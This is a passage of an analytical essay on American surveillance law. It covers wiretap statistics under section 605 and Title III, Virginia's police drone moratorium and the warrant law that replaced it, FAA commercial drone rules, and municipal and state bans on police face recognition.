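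The FBI's figures also allow an early test of displacement. From 1954 to 1965 an agent needed the attorney general's approval for a wiretap but not for a microphone, and the committee pointed out that a microphone would often have provided equivalent coverage without the formal request. Between 1954 and 1960 wiretaps fell from 322 to 115 and microphones fell from 99 to 74, whereas microphones should have increased if agents had switched to them. Microphones did become a larger share of the total, so the difference in paperwork may have had a small effect.

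In 1965 microphones came under the same approval rule as wiretaps, and President Johnson restricted wiretaps to national security investigations. The FBI had installed 106 microphones in 1964, and by 1967 it had none in use. Political pressure probably contributed more to this decline than the approval rule did. Hoover told the attorney general that he was cutting back because other agencies' conduct had alarmed Congress and the public, and he halved the number of devices while a Senate subcommittee was investigating. Federal wiretapping was therefore close to its lowest level under the ban just before Congress legalized it.

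### City police under three kinds of law

City police probably did far more wiretapping than the FBI. In 1956 an endowment of the Pennsylvania Bar Association hired Samuel Dash, a former district attorney of Philadelphia, to find out how much they did. Dash wrote *The Eavesdroppers* (1959) with an engineer, Richard Schwartz, and a legal scholar, Robert Knowlton. The team spent sixteen months in twelve cities, and Dash interviewed more than 300 people, nearly all of whom refused to speak on the record.

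The study divided the states into those that permitted police wiretaps under court supervision, those that prohibited them, and those with no law on the subject. This is close to the comparison one would want, and the results were much the same in all three groups. In *The Wiretapping-Eavesdropping Problem*, Senator Hennings (1960), whose subcommittee heard Dash's evidence, recounts Dash's testimony that police tapped illegally in every major city the team examined. In Chicago, where state law prohibited wiretapping, the police had an intelligence unit of more than forty officers who did nothing but tap wires. In Los Angeles, also under a state ban, the police hired private specialists. Federal prosecutors posed little threat to them, having brought only one person to trial for wiretapping since 1934.

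New York had required a court order since 1938. According to the district attorney of Kings County, the city's police and five district attorneys obtained 480 orders in 1952. Dash estimated that the city's police alone ran at least 18,000 taps a year, based on police checking out equipment and on reports from plainclothes officers. A former telephone company employee told him that nine in ten taps had no order, which would put the total for 1952 nearer 4,800. Neither figure is solid, and one is almost four times the other, but by either one the official count would have covered only a small fraction of the wiretapping.

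Attorney General William Rogers, a former New York prosecutor, thought the court order added very little. He told a House subcommittee in 1953 that he could not recall any difficulty in getting one. Dash also found that investigators avoided the few judges who asked questions. New York's permission law therefore restrained its police no better than the bans in California and Illinois did. In all three states, nobody checked for illegal wiretaps or punished the officers responsible.

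### What Title III requires

Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 replaced section 605 as the main federal law on police wiretaps. The Supreme Court had already indicated much of what it would need to contain when it struck down New York's eavesdropping statute in Berger v. New York (1967). Besides the sixty-day orders and the missing duty to name a crime, the justices objected that police did not have to describe the conversations they wanted, that they could keep listening after they had heard what they needed, and that nobody had to notify the target or report back to the judge. Congress wrote a condition to meet each objection, and later reformers have wanted to copy the result for face recognition.

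A state detective may listen to a drug dealer's calls only if the state has a wiretap statute at least as strict as the federal one. The crime must be a listed one, the principal prosecutor must approve, and the detective must show probable cause and that ordinary methods will not work. The judge must also have reason to believe that the telephone has some connection with the crime.

During the thirty days of an order, officers must minimize what they intercept. For telephone calls, this usually means that someone listens live and stops recording when the conversation is unrelated to the investigation. Afterwards the judge seals the recordings. The target normally receives notice and can try to have unlawful evidence excluded, and anyone whose calls are illegally intercepted can sue. Judges must report each order or denial by the end of January, and prosecutors must send further details by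 the end of March, according to U.S. Courts. Section 605 had no reporting requirement.

The thirty-day limit can be extended repeatedly. In 2015 a racketeering investigation in Queens, New York, ended a wiretap that had run for 913 days on thirty extensions, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2015* (2016). Even with minimization, wiretaps pick up much irrelevant talk. The average wiretap in 2005 intercepted 2,835 communications, and prosecutors classed about 22 percent of them as incriminating. By 2015 the average had risen to 6,422, with about 23 percent classed as incriminating, according to the Administrative Office's table *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*. In one Arizona drug case the police intercepted 412,298 conversations, and fewer than 4 percent were incriminating.

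Multiplying these averages by the number of wiretaps installed gives roughly 4.8 million intercepted communications in 2005 and 17.7 million in 2015. The number installed rose by only 63 percent over that period. A condition that controls the number of wiretaps does little to control how much each one collects, especially when people text more.

### National security wiretaps continue

Title III provided that nothing in the act limited the president's constitutional power to protect national security, and the FBI went on installing wiretaps without warrants. In 1972 the Supreme Court required a warrant for surveillance of domestic groups with no foreign connection, in a case usually called Keith after the trial judge. The number of warrantless wiretaps still rose, from 108 that year to 190 in 1974.

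Whether federal use of wiretaps and microphones rose after the 1968 act depends on the starting year. The FBI had 366 of these devices in 1964, the last full year before Johnson's restrictions, and 113 in 1967. Adding its warrantless devices to the federal court orders under Title III gives 402 in 1971 and 353 in 1974, about three times the 1967 figure but close to the 1964 one. The FBI's early figures also leave out other agencies' taps, and its devices often ran far longer than a thirty-day order, so the total hours of listening may well have fallen.

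1967 is probably the better starting point because, unlike 1964, it reflects a policy. But that policy was only three years old and depended on the president and attorney general. Ramsey Clark, the attorney general who prohibited wiretaps outside national security cases in June 1967, left office in January 1969. Title III, the new statute, did not change between 1968 and 1971, but federal judges approved no wiretaps under it in 1968, 33 in 1969 and 285 in 1971.

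### Court orders from 1968 to 2025

The table gives selected years from the official series. Figures up to 2018 are from *Title III Wiretap Orders*, a compilation by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), and later figures are from the judiciary's yearly reports.

| Year | Federal orders | State orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 0 | 174 | 174 |
| 1971 | 285 | 531 | 816 |
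| 1973 | 130 | 734 | 864 |
| 1979 | 87 | 466 | 553 |
| 1990 | 324 | 548 | 872 |
| 2000 | 479 | 711 | 1,190 |
| 2005 | 625 | 1,148 | 1,773 |
| 2010 | 1,207 | 1,987 | 3,194 |
| 2015 | 1,403 | 2,745 | 4,148 |
| 2018 | 1,457 | 1,480 | 2,937 |
| 2020 | 1,297 | 1,080 | 2,377 |
| 2022 | 1,274 | 1,132 | 2,406 |
| 2024 | 1,290 | 1,007 | 2,297 |
| 2025 | 873 | 862 | 1,735 |

These are the totals as first published. Prosecutors may delay a report while an investigation is ongoing, so each year's total rises as late reports arrive. By March 2016, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts had raised its figure for 2014 from 3,554 to 4,420, and its revised totals for 2012 and 2013 also exceeded 4,300. The 2015 peak of 4,148 orders is therefore a peak only among first-published totals. Late reports will have raised the 2015 figure too, but the true peak could be any year from 2012 to 2015.

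The details are less complete than the totals. In 2015 prosecutors sent no information on 1,369 of the orders that judges reported, a third of them. The share was 36 percent in 2019, according to that year's report as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Extent of Legally Authorized Wiretapping in US*, and 19 percent in 2025. Some of the data that prosecutors do send appear to be wrong. The average cost of a wiretap fell by 95 percent in 2024, and a footnote in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024* explains that the reported cost of wiretaps in Suffolk, New York, had totaled $4.5 billion the year before. The reports for 2024 and 2025 also exclude any return that failed the office's data checks, a rule that the 2015 report does not mention. If the office has become stricter, some of the recent fall may be due to a change in counting.

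The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder notes that prosecutors and judges have criticized the reports as outdated and incomplete, but that no other regularly published account goes beyond anecdote. The long-run trends are large enough to be meaningful despite these faults, but changes of a few percent from one year to the next mean little.

### Why judges almost never refuse

EPIC's yearly figures add up to 73,006 orders and 44 denials from 1968 to 2018. EPIC's own total is lower because it stops at 2017. Judges refused about one application in 365 during the first eleven years. They refused five in 1972, the most in any year. From 2000 to 2018 they refused zero to two a year, or about one application in 3,700.

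Courthouse News' *Surge in Wiretaps Across the Country*, a report on the 2013 figures, said state judges had "rubber-stamped" 2,100 wiretaps. Refusals became rarer as applications multiplied, which could mean that judges had less time or had grown used to saying yes. The same figures would also fit if prosecutors had learned what judges wanted and stopped bringing weak cases.

Investigators installed wiretaps under 2,753 of the 2,779 orders from 2015 that prosecutors reported on. This is weak evidence that applying takes some effort, since police would otherwise probably collect more orders than they used. Wiretaps are also expensive, averaging $92,963 in 2025 among the 804 orders with cost data, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. That price gives police chiefs a reason to reject weak requests before they reach a judge, but it would do so even without a warrant law.

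New York provides a more direct test, because its conditions for wiretap orders became tighter while approval remained nearly automatic. The city's police obtained 671 orders in 1964 under the old statute, when judges practically never refused a district attorney. In 1969, the first full year of Title III, state judges across the country approved 268. Even if all of those had come from New York City, the city's total would have fallen by 60 percent. Judges nationwide refused only two applications that year.

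Some of the fall may have been temporary, since New York had to write a new statute after Berger. The two counts may also treat renewals differently. State orders passed 671 again in 1973, and by then more states were contributing to the total. The comparison still supports defenders of permission laws, because judges approved nearly all applications under both statutes but received very different numbers of them.

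### Why the number of orders rose

Herman Schwartz and Spritzer warned in 1969 that legal wiretapping would spread, and the early counts seemed to support them. Orders rose almost fivefold between 1968 and 1973, although the 1968 count covers only part of a year. They then fell by more than a third by 1979 and did not pass the 1973 level until 1990. From 1990 to 2015 they grew by about 6 percent a year.

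That pattern fits poorly with the view that the law drove the growth of wiretapping by making it respectable. Such an effect should have been strongest when legal approval was new, and nothing explains why it would pause for seventeen years. The government's interest in drugs did change, however. Federal orders rose from 81 in 1980 to 289 in 1984 and 554 in 1994, and by 2005 narcotics was the main offence in 81 percent of all applications.

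The average cost of a wiretap also fell, from $63,011 in 2004 to $39,485 in 2014, while the number of orders doubled. Lower costs may have led police to use wiretaps more, but the average would also fall if large investigations needed more orders and shared staff among them. In 2015, 96 percent of orders were for portable devices, and a dealer who keeps changing phones can require a new order each time. Some of the growth in orders may therefore be growth in phones per suspect.

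Legitimation explains what wiretaps were used for better than it explains how many there were. The case for wiretapping in 1961 rested on murder, treason and kidnapping. In 2015 homicide and assault together accounted for 221 wiretap orders, about 5 percent of the total. The 1968 statute covered drug offences from the start, so police did not have to stretch the law to reach them, but the everyday use of wiretaps was very different from the cases that had persuaded the public.

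The legal power to wiretap spread much further than its use. Hennings described only "a few states" with laws authorizing police wiretaps in 1960. By 2015 there were forty-four, as well as the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, so Schwartz was right that other states would follow once Congress acted. But only twenty-eight of the forty-eight jurisdictions with such laws reported a wiretap that year, much as in 2025. Six states accounted for 89 percent of the state applications, and California alone for 41 percent. Title III sets the same federal minimum for all of them, and within its limits the amount of wiretapping seems to depend mostly on local prosecutors' budgets and how much they want to use wiretaps.

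### Why the number has fallen since 2015

First-published totals fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, mostly before 2025. The sharpest drop before 2025 was 26 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and the total never recovered. California again accounted for much of the decline. Its share of state orders implies a fall from about 1,125 orders in 2015 to 320 in 2025, a third of the national decrease. Changes in the national total therefore partly reflect the habits of a few California prosecutors, not just the effect of a federal statute.

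The 2025 figure makes the decline look more sudden than it was. If the Drug Enforcement Administration's backlog made 2024 unusually high, 2023 is a fairer comparison. The total that year was about 2,100, and orders fell by 17 percent over the next two years. Homeland Security's investigators also reported only 23 wiretaps in 2025, down from 133, and blamed government shutdowns, staff losses and reorganization, and new enforcement priorities.

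The agency figures do not fit the federal total well. The drug agency's wiretaps fell by 741, but all federal orders fell by only 417. In 2024 the two agencies' wiretaps add up to exactly 1,290, the total for all federal agencies, which would leave none for the FBI. Either the agency counts follow a different rule from the totals or one of them is wrong, so the backlog can explain the direction of the change but not its size.

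New legal restrictions cannot explain the longer decline in wiretaps, because Title III required much the same steps in 2025 as in 2015. The existing conditions may have contributed by becoming more burdensome as costs rose. An average wiretap cost more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2015, an increase far above inflation. Over the same period, arrests rose from 4,448 to 5,633 while wiretaps fell, which might mean that police had dropped the least productive ones. That inference is weak because a few large cases can change the total, and one Florida circuit accounted for 869 of the arrests in 2025.

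Encryption better explains the decline in wiretapping. Officials encountered it in 13 of the wiretaps reported for 2015, and The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) used the figures to dispute the Obama administration's complaints that encryption was increasingly obstructing investigations. Ten years later officials encountered it in 525 wiretaps, 30 percent of a much smaller total, and could not read the messages in 486 of them. Spending $90,000 on a wiretap is poor value if the messages are unreadable. Wiretapping would therefore have declined under almost any law, including one with no conditions.

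The type of interception has changed as well. Telephone calls accounted for 94 percent of installed wiretaps in 2015 (2,578) and 49 percent in 2025 (681). All other types together, including text messages and combinations of methods, grew from about 175 to about 700. Title III governs both calls and electronic messages, but its rule excluding illegally obtained evidence covers only calls and spoken conversations. A defendant who wants intercepted messages excluded has to rely on the Constitution.

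### Surveillance outside the count

The strongest objection to treating the decline as restraint is that investigators may have moved to other techniques. Emails and many text messages stay on a company's servers after they arrive, and police can get them with an ordinary search warrant. That requires probable cause, but it does not require a crime from Title III's list, a senior prosecutor's approval or proof that other methods have failed, and nobody has to listen live. For many purposes, stored messages are nearly as useful as intercepted ones and much cheaper to obtain.

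The official reports leave out most of the likely substitutes for a wiretap. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Reports* page, they exclude interceptions under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a separate court for foreign intelligence cases. They also exclude recordings that one party to the conversation has agreed to. Courts need not report stored messages or location records, and they must report a pen register, which records the numbers a telephone dials, only when police use it together with a wiretap. An investigator who replaced a wiretap with any of these methods would reduce the official count without reducing surveillance by the same amount.

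Telephone and internet companies publish how many demands for data they receive, and American intelligence agencies publish yearly statistics on their own surveillance. A company's total counts a murder investigation and a minor fraud alike, and none of these sources records which requests took the place of a wiretap. Growth in these figures could reflect police replacing wiretaps with data requests, or police having more records to ask for.

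The timing only partly supports the idea that stored data displaced wiretaps. Police could already obtain stored emails and text messages during the years when wiretaps were increasing fastest, so stored data did not replace wiretaps as soon as it became available. Police probably used both, with wiretaps in large drug cases and stored records in many others, until encryption made wiretaps less valuable. Location records would then have become more attractive, because encrypting a message does not hide where the phone was.

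Congress could make this measurable without restricting surveillance by extending Title III's reporting duty to warrants for stored messages and location data. Judges would have to list the offence and the agency, as they already do for wiretaps. If drug cases accounted for most of the growth in those warrants after 2015, a switch from wiretaps to warrants would probably explain much of the fall in wiretaps.

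## Drone use before and after moratoria were replaced

Congress changed the wiretap rules for the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare. Drone rules came from the states. Virginia's police and regulators went from a moratorium to a warrant requirement on July 1, 2015, while neighbouring Maryland had no such rule. But nobody counts drone flights the way the courts count wiretaps, so the evidence consists of the laws, a few tallies of agencies that own drones, and what police have told reporters.

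### Two years without police drones

The Virginia General Assembly's 2013 moratorium barred police and regulators from flying drones, but not from buying them. It allowed five exceptions. Three were for public alerts: Amber Alerts for abducted children, Senior Alerts for missing older people, and Blue Alerts for suspects in attacks on police officers. The other two were for search and rescue when someone was in immediate danger, and for training for any of these uses. The moratorium did not cover university research, National Guard training, or work outside law enforcement such as assessing floods and wildfires.

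The moratorium restrained one sheriff's office that wanted to fly drones. In February 2014 the office in rural Wise County, which had 45 deputies, bought two small drones for $400 each. That July, The Washington Times (2014) reported that the drones were locked in the sheriff's office and had made only a few test flights nearby. Sheriff Ronnie Oakes wanted to use them to find lost hikers and marijuana patches, and in drug raids perhaps once every couple of months.

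The county's prosecutor, Ron Elkins, looked for a way around the moratorium, which prohibited the use of an "unmanned aircraft system". He asked the state attorney general whether a single drone flown under a search warrant counted as a system, suggesting that the term better described a squadron that regularly caught speeding drivers. The ACLU of Virginia called this an attempt to gut the law. Evidently, even a one-page ban can leave its users room for interpretation too.

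Few other Virginia agencies seem to have wanted drones yet. The State Police and the forces of Fairfax, Prince William and Arlington counties and the city of Alexandria all told the newspaper they owned none. Demand was low across the country. *Public Safety Drones* (Gettinger, 2018), a count of police, fire and emergency agencies by Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, found at least 148 that had started programmes between 2009 and 2015. Virginia later had 2.6 percent of the national total, and the same share of 148 would be about four agencies. The moratorium was therefore easy to keep, and its success is weak evidence of how a ban would hold against strong demand. No one knows how often agencies used the exceptions, because the act did not require them to record flights.

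### The warrant law and its exceptions

Both chambers of Virginia's legislature passed a warrant bill to replace the moratorium, with no votes against it. Governor Terry McAuliffe sided with the police, who wanted fewer restrictions. His homeland security secretary, Brian Moran, said that courts might be closed when lives were at stake and that officers should be able to use whatever a drone recorded in plain sight (Phillips, 2015, *Virginia Drone Legislation Puts A Veto In Plain Sight*). The ACLU replied that the bill already had exceptions for emergencies. It feared that police would fly a drone to watch traffic and then use whatever else it recorded in criminal cases. The House rejected the governor's amendments 69 to 28, according to LegiScan, and he signed the bill on April 30, 2015.

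The law, now section 19.2-60.1 of the state code, prohibits police and regulators from flying a drone unless they are carrying out a search, administrative or inspection warrant or an exception applies. Evidence from an unlawful flight is inadmissible in criminal and civil cases. Federal wiretap law likewise excludes unlawfully intercepted calls from both, but a drone warrant is much easier to get than a wiretap order because the crime need not be on a specified list and the officer need not show that other methods have failed. The law does not require agencies to report flights, so it produces no statistics on drone use.

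The 2015 act was looser than the moratorium because it let police fly drones with a warrant. But the moratorium was about to expire, and if the General Assembly had passed nothing, the state would have had no drone statute restricting its police.

Virginia's replacement law kept the moratorium's exceptions for emergencies and training, and legislators have since added to them. The table compares the moratorium with the law in force in August 2026, using the text of the Code of Virginia section *Use of unmanned aircraft systems by public bodies; search warrant required*.

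| Reason for flying | Moratorium, 2013–2015 | Warrant law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Amber, Senior and Blue Alerts | Allowed | Allowed without a warrant |
| Immediate danger to a person | Search and rescue only | Any such danger, without a warrant |
| Training for permitted uses | Allowed | Allowed without a warrant |
| Consent of a person with legal authority | Not allowed | Allowed without a warrant |
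| Recording a road crash | Not allowed | Allowed without a warrant |
| Planning a felony arrest at a suspect's home, or finding a suspect in hot pursuit | Not allowed | Allowed without a warrant |
| Investigating other drones near government property, critical infrastructure or prisons | Not allowed | Allowed without a warrant |
| Environmental enforcement against permit holders | Not allowed | Allowed without a warrant |

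The exceptions grew from five to eleven, by the two laws' own numbering. The legislature added an exception for crash scenes in 2018 and the two for arrests in 2019, according to *DDIC*, a guide to state drone laws by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers. A 2025 act let civilian employees of police agencies, not just officers, make some of these flights, according to VPAP's *HB2177* (2025). The exception for environmental inspectors took effect in July 2026.

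Some of these changes matter little for surveillance. Photographing a wrecked car by drone saves officers from measuring the road by hand, and environmental inspectors use drones to check sites whose owners already hold permits. The arrest exceptions are closer to what the ACLU worried about, although each applies only to someone the police are already trying to arrest. Legislators also turned down several wider proposals. A 2018 bill would have let police fly tethered drones without a warrant if the property owner agreed and posted a notice. A 2019 bill would have let officers wait up to 30 days before telling people about a drone search. A 2025 bill by Delegate Briana Sewell, described in VPAP's *HB2532* (2025), would have let police survey crime scenes and watch incidents from the air without a warrant.

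A year later Sewell's next version passed the House 97–0 and the Senate 40–0, according to the legislative tracking service PRIA. It would speed up drone warrants and let police fly without one to respond to crime scenes and calls for service on public property, find people who had fled, and watch over officers at an incident. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services (2026) explains in its summary that these changes take effect only if the General Assembly passes them again in 2027. The act also gave the department until December 1, 2026, to write a model policy for police drones. The moratorium had required the same department to draft model rules by November 2013. In 2026 the department had no staff with expertise in drones and expected to need a new analyst at $125,124 a year, according to the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026).

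These amendments support the legitimation argument better than the wiretap law did, because the list of permitted purposes grew after permission. But this took eleven years, each expansion required a separate act, and the widest one is not yet in force. Virginia's legislators moved faster on police face recognition, replacing a near-ban with a permission law within a year.

### How many agencies bought drones

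Virginia agencies did not rush to use drones once the law permitted it. The Global Legal Post's *Law knowledge gap delays drone use in Virginia* found agencies still working out what the new law allowed, what drones cost and what training they needed. Oakes's drones had already been ready for more than a year, but he wanted his deputies to have more practice before they used one for a search warrant. Stafford County's sheriff's office began flying drones in 2016, and the Fairfax, Fauquier, Loudoun and Prince William forces followed, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Drones Help Police Across NoVA* (2023).

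The Bard College project counted 26 Virginia agencies with drones in May 2018 and 41 in March 2020. Across the country, agencies started 258 drone programmes in 2016, more than in all earlier years combined, and 334 in 2017. *Public Safety Drones, 3rd Edition* (Gettinger, 2020) reports that the number of agencies with drones nationwide then rose from 910 in 2018 to 1,578 in 2020. Virginia's growth after 2015 was part of this national increase, and someone looking only at Virginia could easily mistake it for an effect of the new law.

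Comparing states helps separate the two. In its statement on the 2015 act, the ACLU of Virginia named eleven other states that required warrants for police drones: Florida, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Montana, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas, Utah and Wisconsin. The table uses that list to group Gettinger's counts. The last column divides each group's 2020 count by its population in that year's census.

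| | Agencies, 2018 | Agencies, 2020 | Growth | Per million people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 26 | 41 | 58% | 4.8 |
| Florida | 38 | 71 | 87% | 3.3 |
| Wisconsin | 56 | 72 | 29% | 12.2 |
| All twelve warrant states | 345 | 556 | 61% | 5.3 |
| Maryland | 6 | 13 | 117% | 2.1 |
| California | 58 | 140 | 141% | 3.5 |
| All thirty-eight other states | 565 | 1,022 | 81% | 4.5 |
| United States | 910 | 1,578 | 73% | 4.8 |

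By 2020, five years after its moratorium ended, Virginia had as many agencies with drones per person as the country as a whole, so the moratorium had no visible lasting effect. The warrant states had slightly more such agencies per person than the other states, but their numbers were growing more slowly. Supporters of warrant laws could cite the slower growth and critics the higher rate, though neither difference is large enough to be strong evidence. Leaving out Wisconsin reduces the warrant states' rate to 4.9 agencies per million people.

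FOX 5 DC's *Eyes in the sky* compares the totals for Virginia and Maryland, and Virginia's lead looks more striking. But Virginia has 95 counties and 38 independent cities, while Maryland has 23 counties and Baltimore, so many more Virginia governments could have bought a drone, whatever the law said.

The counts have other weaknesses. Gettinger compiled them from local news and public records, so they miss agencies that never disclosed a drone. About 30 percent of the agencies in 2020 were fire or emergency management departments, which police warrant rules mostly do not cover. A state that adopted a warrant rule between 2015 and 2020 is in the wrong group. DJI, the Chinese company that made most of the agencies' drones, helped pay for the 2020 edition, although the centre says it kept control of the research. Above all, the counts measure ownership rather than use, so an agency that flies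 once a year under a warrant counts the same as one that flies every night.

Warrant rules also vary a good deal in strictness. Florida passed its law in 2013, the year of Virginia's moratorium. It let police fly drones with a warrant, against a terrorist threat identified by the federal homeland security secretary, and when quick action was needed to protect life, prevent serious property damage, stop an escape or find a missing person. In 2021 the legislature added exceptions for crowds of fifty or more people, traffic management, and evidence at crime and crash scenes. Florida's exceptions grew in the same direction as Virginia's, and further. The St. Petersburg police, who already had a drone in 2018, now operate 14 alongside a real-time intelligence centre, according to Police1's *‘You’re not going to outrun a drone’* (2026).

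Ohio's rule is deliberately weaker than Virginia's. Police need a warrant for a drone search only when they would need one to search in person, and even then there are exceptions (Police1, *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions*, 2026). This is close to the principle Moran wanted for Virginia in 2015. Ohio's law treats a drone as another way for an officer to look, whereas Virginia's forbids each flight unless the police can name a reason for it.

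### Drones that go first to emergency calls

The newest police programmes put the most pressure on the warrant rule. In a "drone as first responder" programme, police keep drones at fixed sites around a community and launch them from a control room when a call comes in, according to CJTTEC's guide for police agencies, *Drone as First Responder*. The drone usually arrives before any officer.

Fairfax County, whose police owned no drones in 2014, started a drone first responder programme in autumn 2025. On the first 100 missions, the drone arrived first more than 70 percent of the time and took less than 90 seconds on average, according to FFXnow's *Fairfax County police report early success with ‘Drone as First Responder’ program* (2026). The county plans 18 launch sites. Newport News now has eight drones at four locations, according to WTKR's *Newport News launches drone first responder program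 for police and fire*. Chesterfield County launches from the grounds of three schools.

Police cannot get a warrant in 90 seconds, so in Virginia these programmes have to rely almost entirely on exceptions to the warrant requirement, mainly the one for cases where a drone is "necessary to alleviate an immediate danger to any person". For these flights, the requirement works as a ban with an exception for emergencies rather than as a permission that police can apply for.

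That prohibition does seem to limit police drone use. Bob Blakely, an assistant police chief in Fairfax, told county supervisors that state law allowed flights without a warrant only for "life safety". He hoped the department could one day send drones to other crimes, such as burglaries of businesses, where a drone could spot a stolen vehicle behind the building or someone coming out of the door. Like Wise County's sheriff in 2014, the department had the drones, the pilots and the wish to use them, but the law prevented these wider uses. The Richmonder's *Chesterfield now using drones to assist emergency response* reports that Chesterfield's police also say they will mainly send drones where responders are at risk and will not use them for patrol.

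The limit depends on how police interpret "immediate danger", and the statute does not specify who decides whether it exists. Officers make that judgment first, and a judge may never review it unless the flight produces evidence that a defendant challenges. Some signs suggest that police read their powers broadly. Around 2020, a captain in Stafford, whose office had flown about 300 missions in four years, told FOX 5 DC that the office needed a warrant when no crime or disaster had occurred. The statute is stricter, since a past crime does not by itself excuse police from getting a warrant.

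Launching faster may make it harder to judge whether a drone is needed. Fairfax has added artificial intelligence that assesses 911 calls as they come in, so a drone can leave while the dispatcher is still gathering information, according to Fairfax County Police Department's *FCPD's Drone as First Responder Program Earns National Best in Category Award* (2026). Police will then know less about the danger when they launch. Some of those flights will turn out to be unnecessary, and the drone will have filmed whatever lay along the way.

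Sewell's 2026 act would settle many of these doubts in favour of the police. Officers on their way to a call could send a drone to look over public property even if nobody was in danger. Blakely's burglaries are a harder case because the back of a shop is usually private property. Police would probably have to rely on the provision for watching incidents to keep officers safe, which is broad enough to cover many situations.

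If the General Assembly passes the act again in 2027, Virginia will offer a much better before-and-after test than it did in 2015, because the drones, launch sites and pilots will be the same immediately before and after the change. Chesterfield already publishes its flight logs, so researchers could compare the calls its drones attend in each period. A sudden rise in flights to minor incidents would suggest that the warrant rule had been restraining police. Little change could mean that police had no use for the wider power, or that they had already been stretching the emergency exception.

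### Commercial flight

The federal government at first prohibited commercial drone flights but intended to end the ban. The Washington Times noted that by mid-2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace, had approved some police drones but still regarded commercial flight as illegal. That September, the FAA began granting exemptions one at a time under a 2012 act of Congress, starting with six film and video companies. Applicants had to describe the aircraft and the planned work, and the person flying the drone needed a conventional pilot's certificate. The FAA granted more than 5,000 exemptions in about two years.

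In August 2016, a general rule called Part 107 replaced most of that paperwork. Anyone who passes a written test can fly a registered drone weighing less than 55 pounds for pay, normally no higher than 400 feet, without getting approval for each job. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, the FAA moved from specific permits to a general one. By 2025 it had certified more than 400,000 drone pilots, and companies had registered more than 400,000 commercial drones. These figures are not directly comparable with the number of exemptions, since one exemption could cover several pilots and aircraft, but commercial drone flight had clearly become common.

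Regulators wanted that growth, so it does not show that a safeguard backfired. Part 107 continued to restrict some uses. At first it barred flights at night and over bystanders unless the operator had a waiver, and the FAA relaxed both limits in 2021. It also requires the drone to stay within sight of the pilot or, under some conditions, an observer. That rule restricts inspecting long pipelines and power lines, and it makes large-scale parcel delivery impractical without further approval. It also affects police, because a pilot in a control room cannot see a drone two miles away.

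The FAA kept deciding case by case whether to allow flights beyond the operator's sight. In August 2025 it proposed a general rule for these flights, with permits for smaller operations and more demanding certificates for larger or riskier ones. As with the exemptions of 2014, the agency moved from individual approvals towards standard conditions once it had some experience. It used the waivers partly to learn what those conditions should be.

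It is hard to say how much of the boom Part 107 caused, because small drones were improving and getting cheaper in the same years. Of the 161 agencies in Gettinger's 2018 count whose drone source was known, 74 had received a drone as a donation. Only 80 of the 910 agencies in the full count also flew crewed aircraft, so for most of them a drone made aerial observation possible for the first time. New police programmes jumped in 2016, the year Part 107 took effect, but a capable drone by then cost a small fraction of what a helicopter did.

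Price, though, is a poor explanation for why people who already owned drones limited how they used them. Wise County's deputies left theirs in a locked office, Fairfax's police did not send theirs to shop burglaries, and companies with aircraft able to fly for miles kept them within sight or applied for a waiver. All had reasons to use their drones more freely. These cases are better evidence that the rules constrained drone use than any count of agencies, but they come from operators willing to talk about the rules they were following. Illegal flights are much less likely to appear in a newspaper or a federal register.

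## Police face recognition under bans and under rules

A ban on police face recognition is easy to get round and hard to check, because an officer can identify someone with only a photograph and a colleague in another force who will run the search. Flying a drone, by contrast, requires an aircraft and a pilot.

Police use face recognition in two ways. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a still image of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and software compares it with mugshots or driving licence photos and lists possible matches. In live identification, cameras scan everyone who walks past and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. American police almost always run retrospective searches, while British police do a great deal of both.

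### What became of the American bans

San Francisco was the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition, as Mehrotra reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (2019). The ban was still in force five years later, but according to SFist (2024), a ballot measure that voters approved in March 2024 lets the police use drones equipped with the technology.

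Virginia's restriction lasted a year. From July 2021 no local police agency could buy or use face recognition unless a statute expressly authorized it, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy (2022). No such statute existed, so the rule worked as a ban, but police could also see from it exactly what to ask legislators for. Eight months after the rule took effect, lawmakers approved a bill granting the authorization (Insurance Journal, *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology*, 2022).

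New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance tech* reports that the council acted a month after the outlet revealed that police were using the technology, which they had denied for years. The ban lasted until July 2022, when the council voted 4–2 during a surge in violent crime to let police request searches in violent crime investigations, according to Police Magazine (2022).

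California adopted a narrower moratorium, which barred police from using face recognition on body camera footage from January 2020 until a sunset clause ended the law on January 1, 2023. According to the findings in a later bill (California Legislature, 2023), the moratorium ended a mobile face recognition programme in the San Diego area that had not led to a single arrest or prosecution in seven years. The law did restrain police, but they lost little by giving up a tool that had not helped them.

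Supporters of the moratorium failed to renew it in 2022. A bill to bring it back for another three years failed the next year. ACLU of Northern California's *Pass the Freedom from Face Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* explains that the bill's backers ultimately wanted a total prohibition. In 2024 legislators instead considered a permission law that would have stopped police from making an arrest or search based solely on a match. That bill also failed, and ID Tech Wire credits opponents of face recognition with defeating it. California therefore went from a moratorium to no state rule, partly because people who wanted a ban would not accept conditions on police use instead.

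Baltimore's moratorium, which never covered the city's police, expired at about the same time. A community organizer told Baltimore Beat that the technology would be used and that people could do nothing about it.

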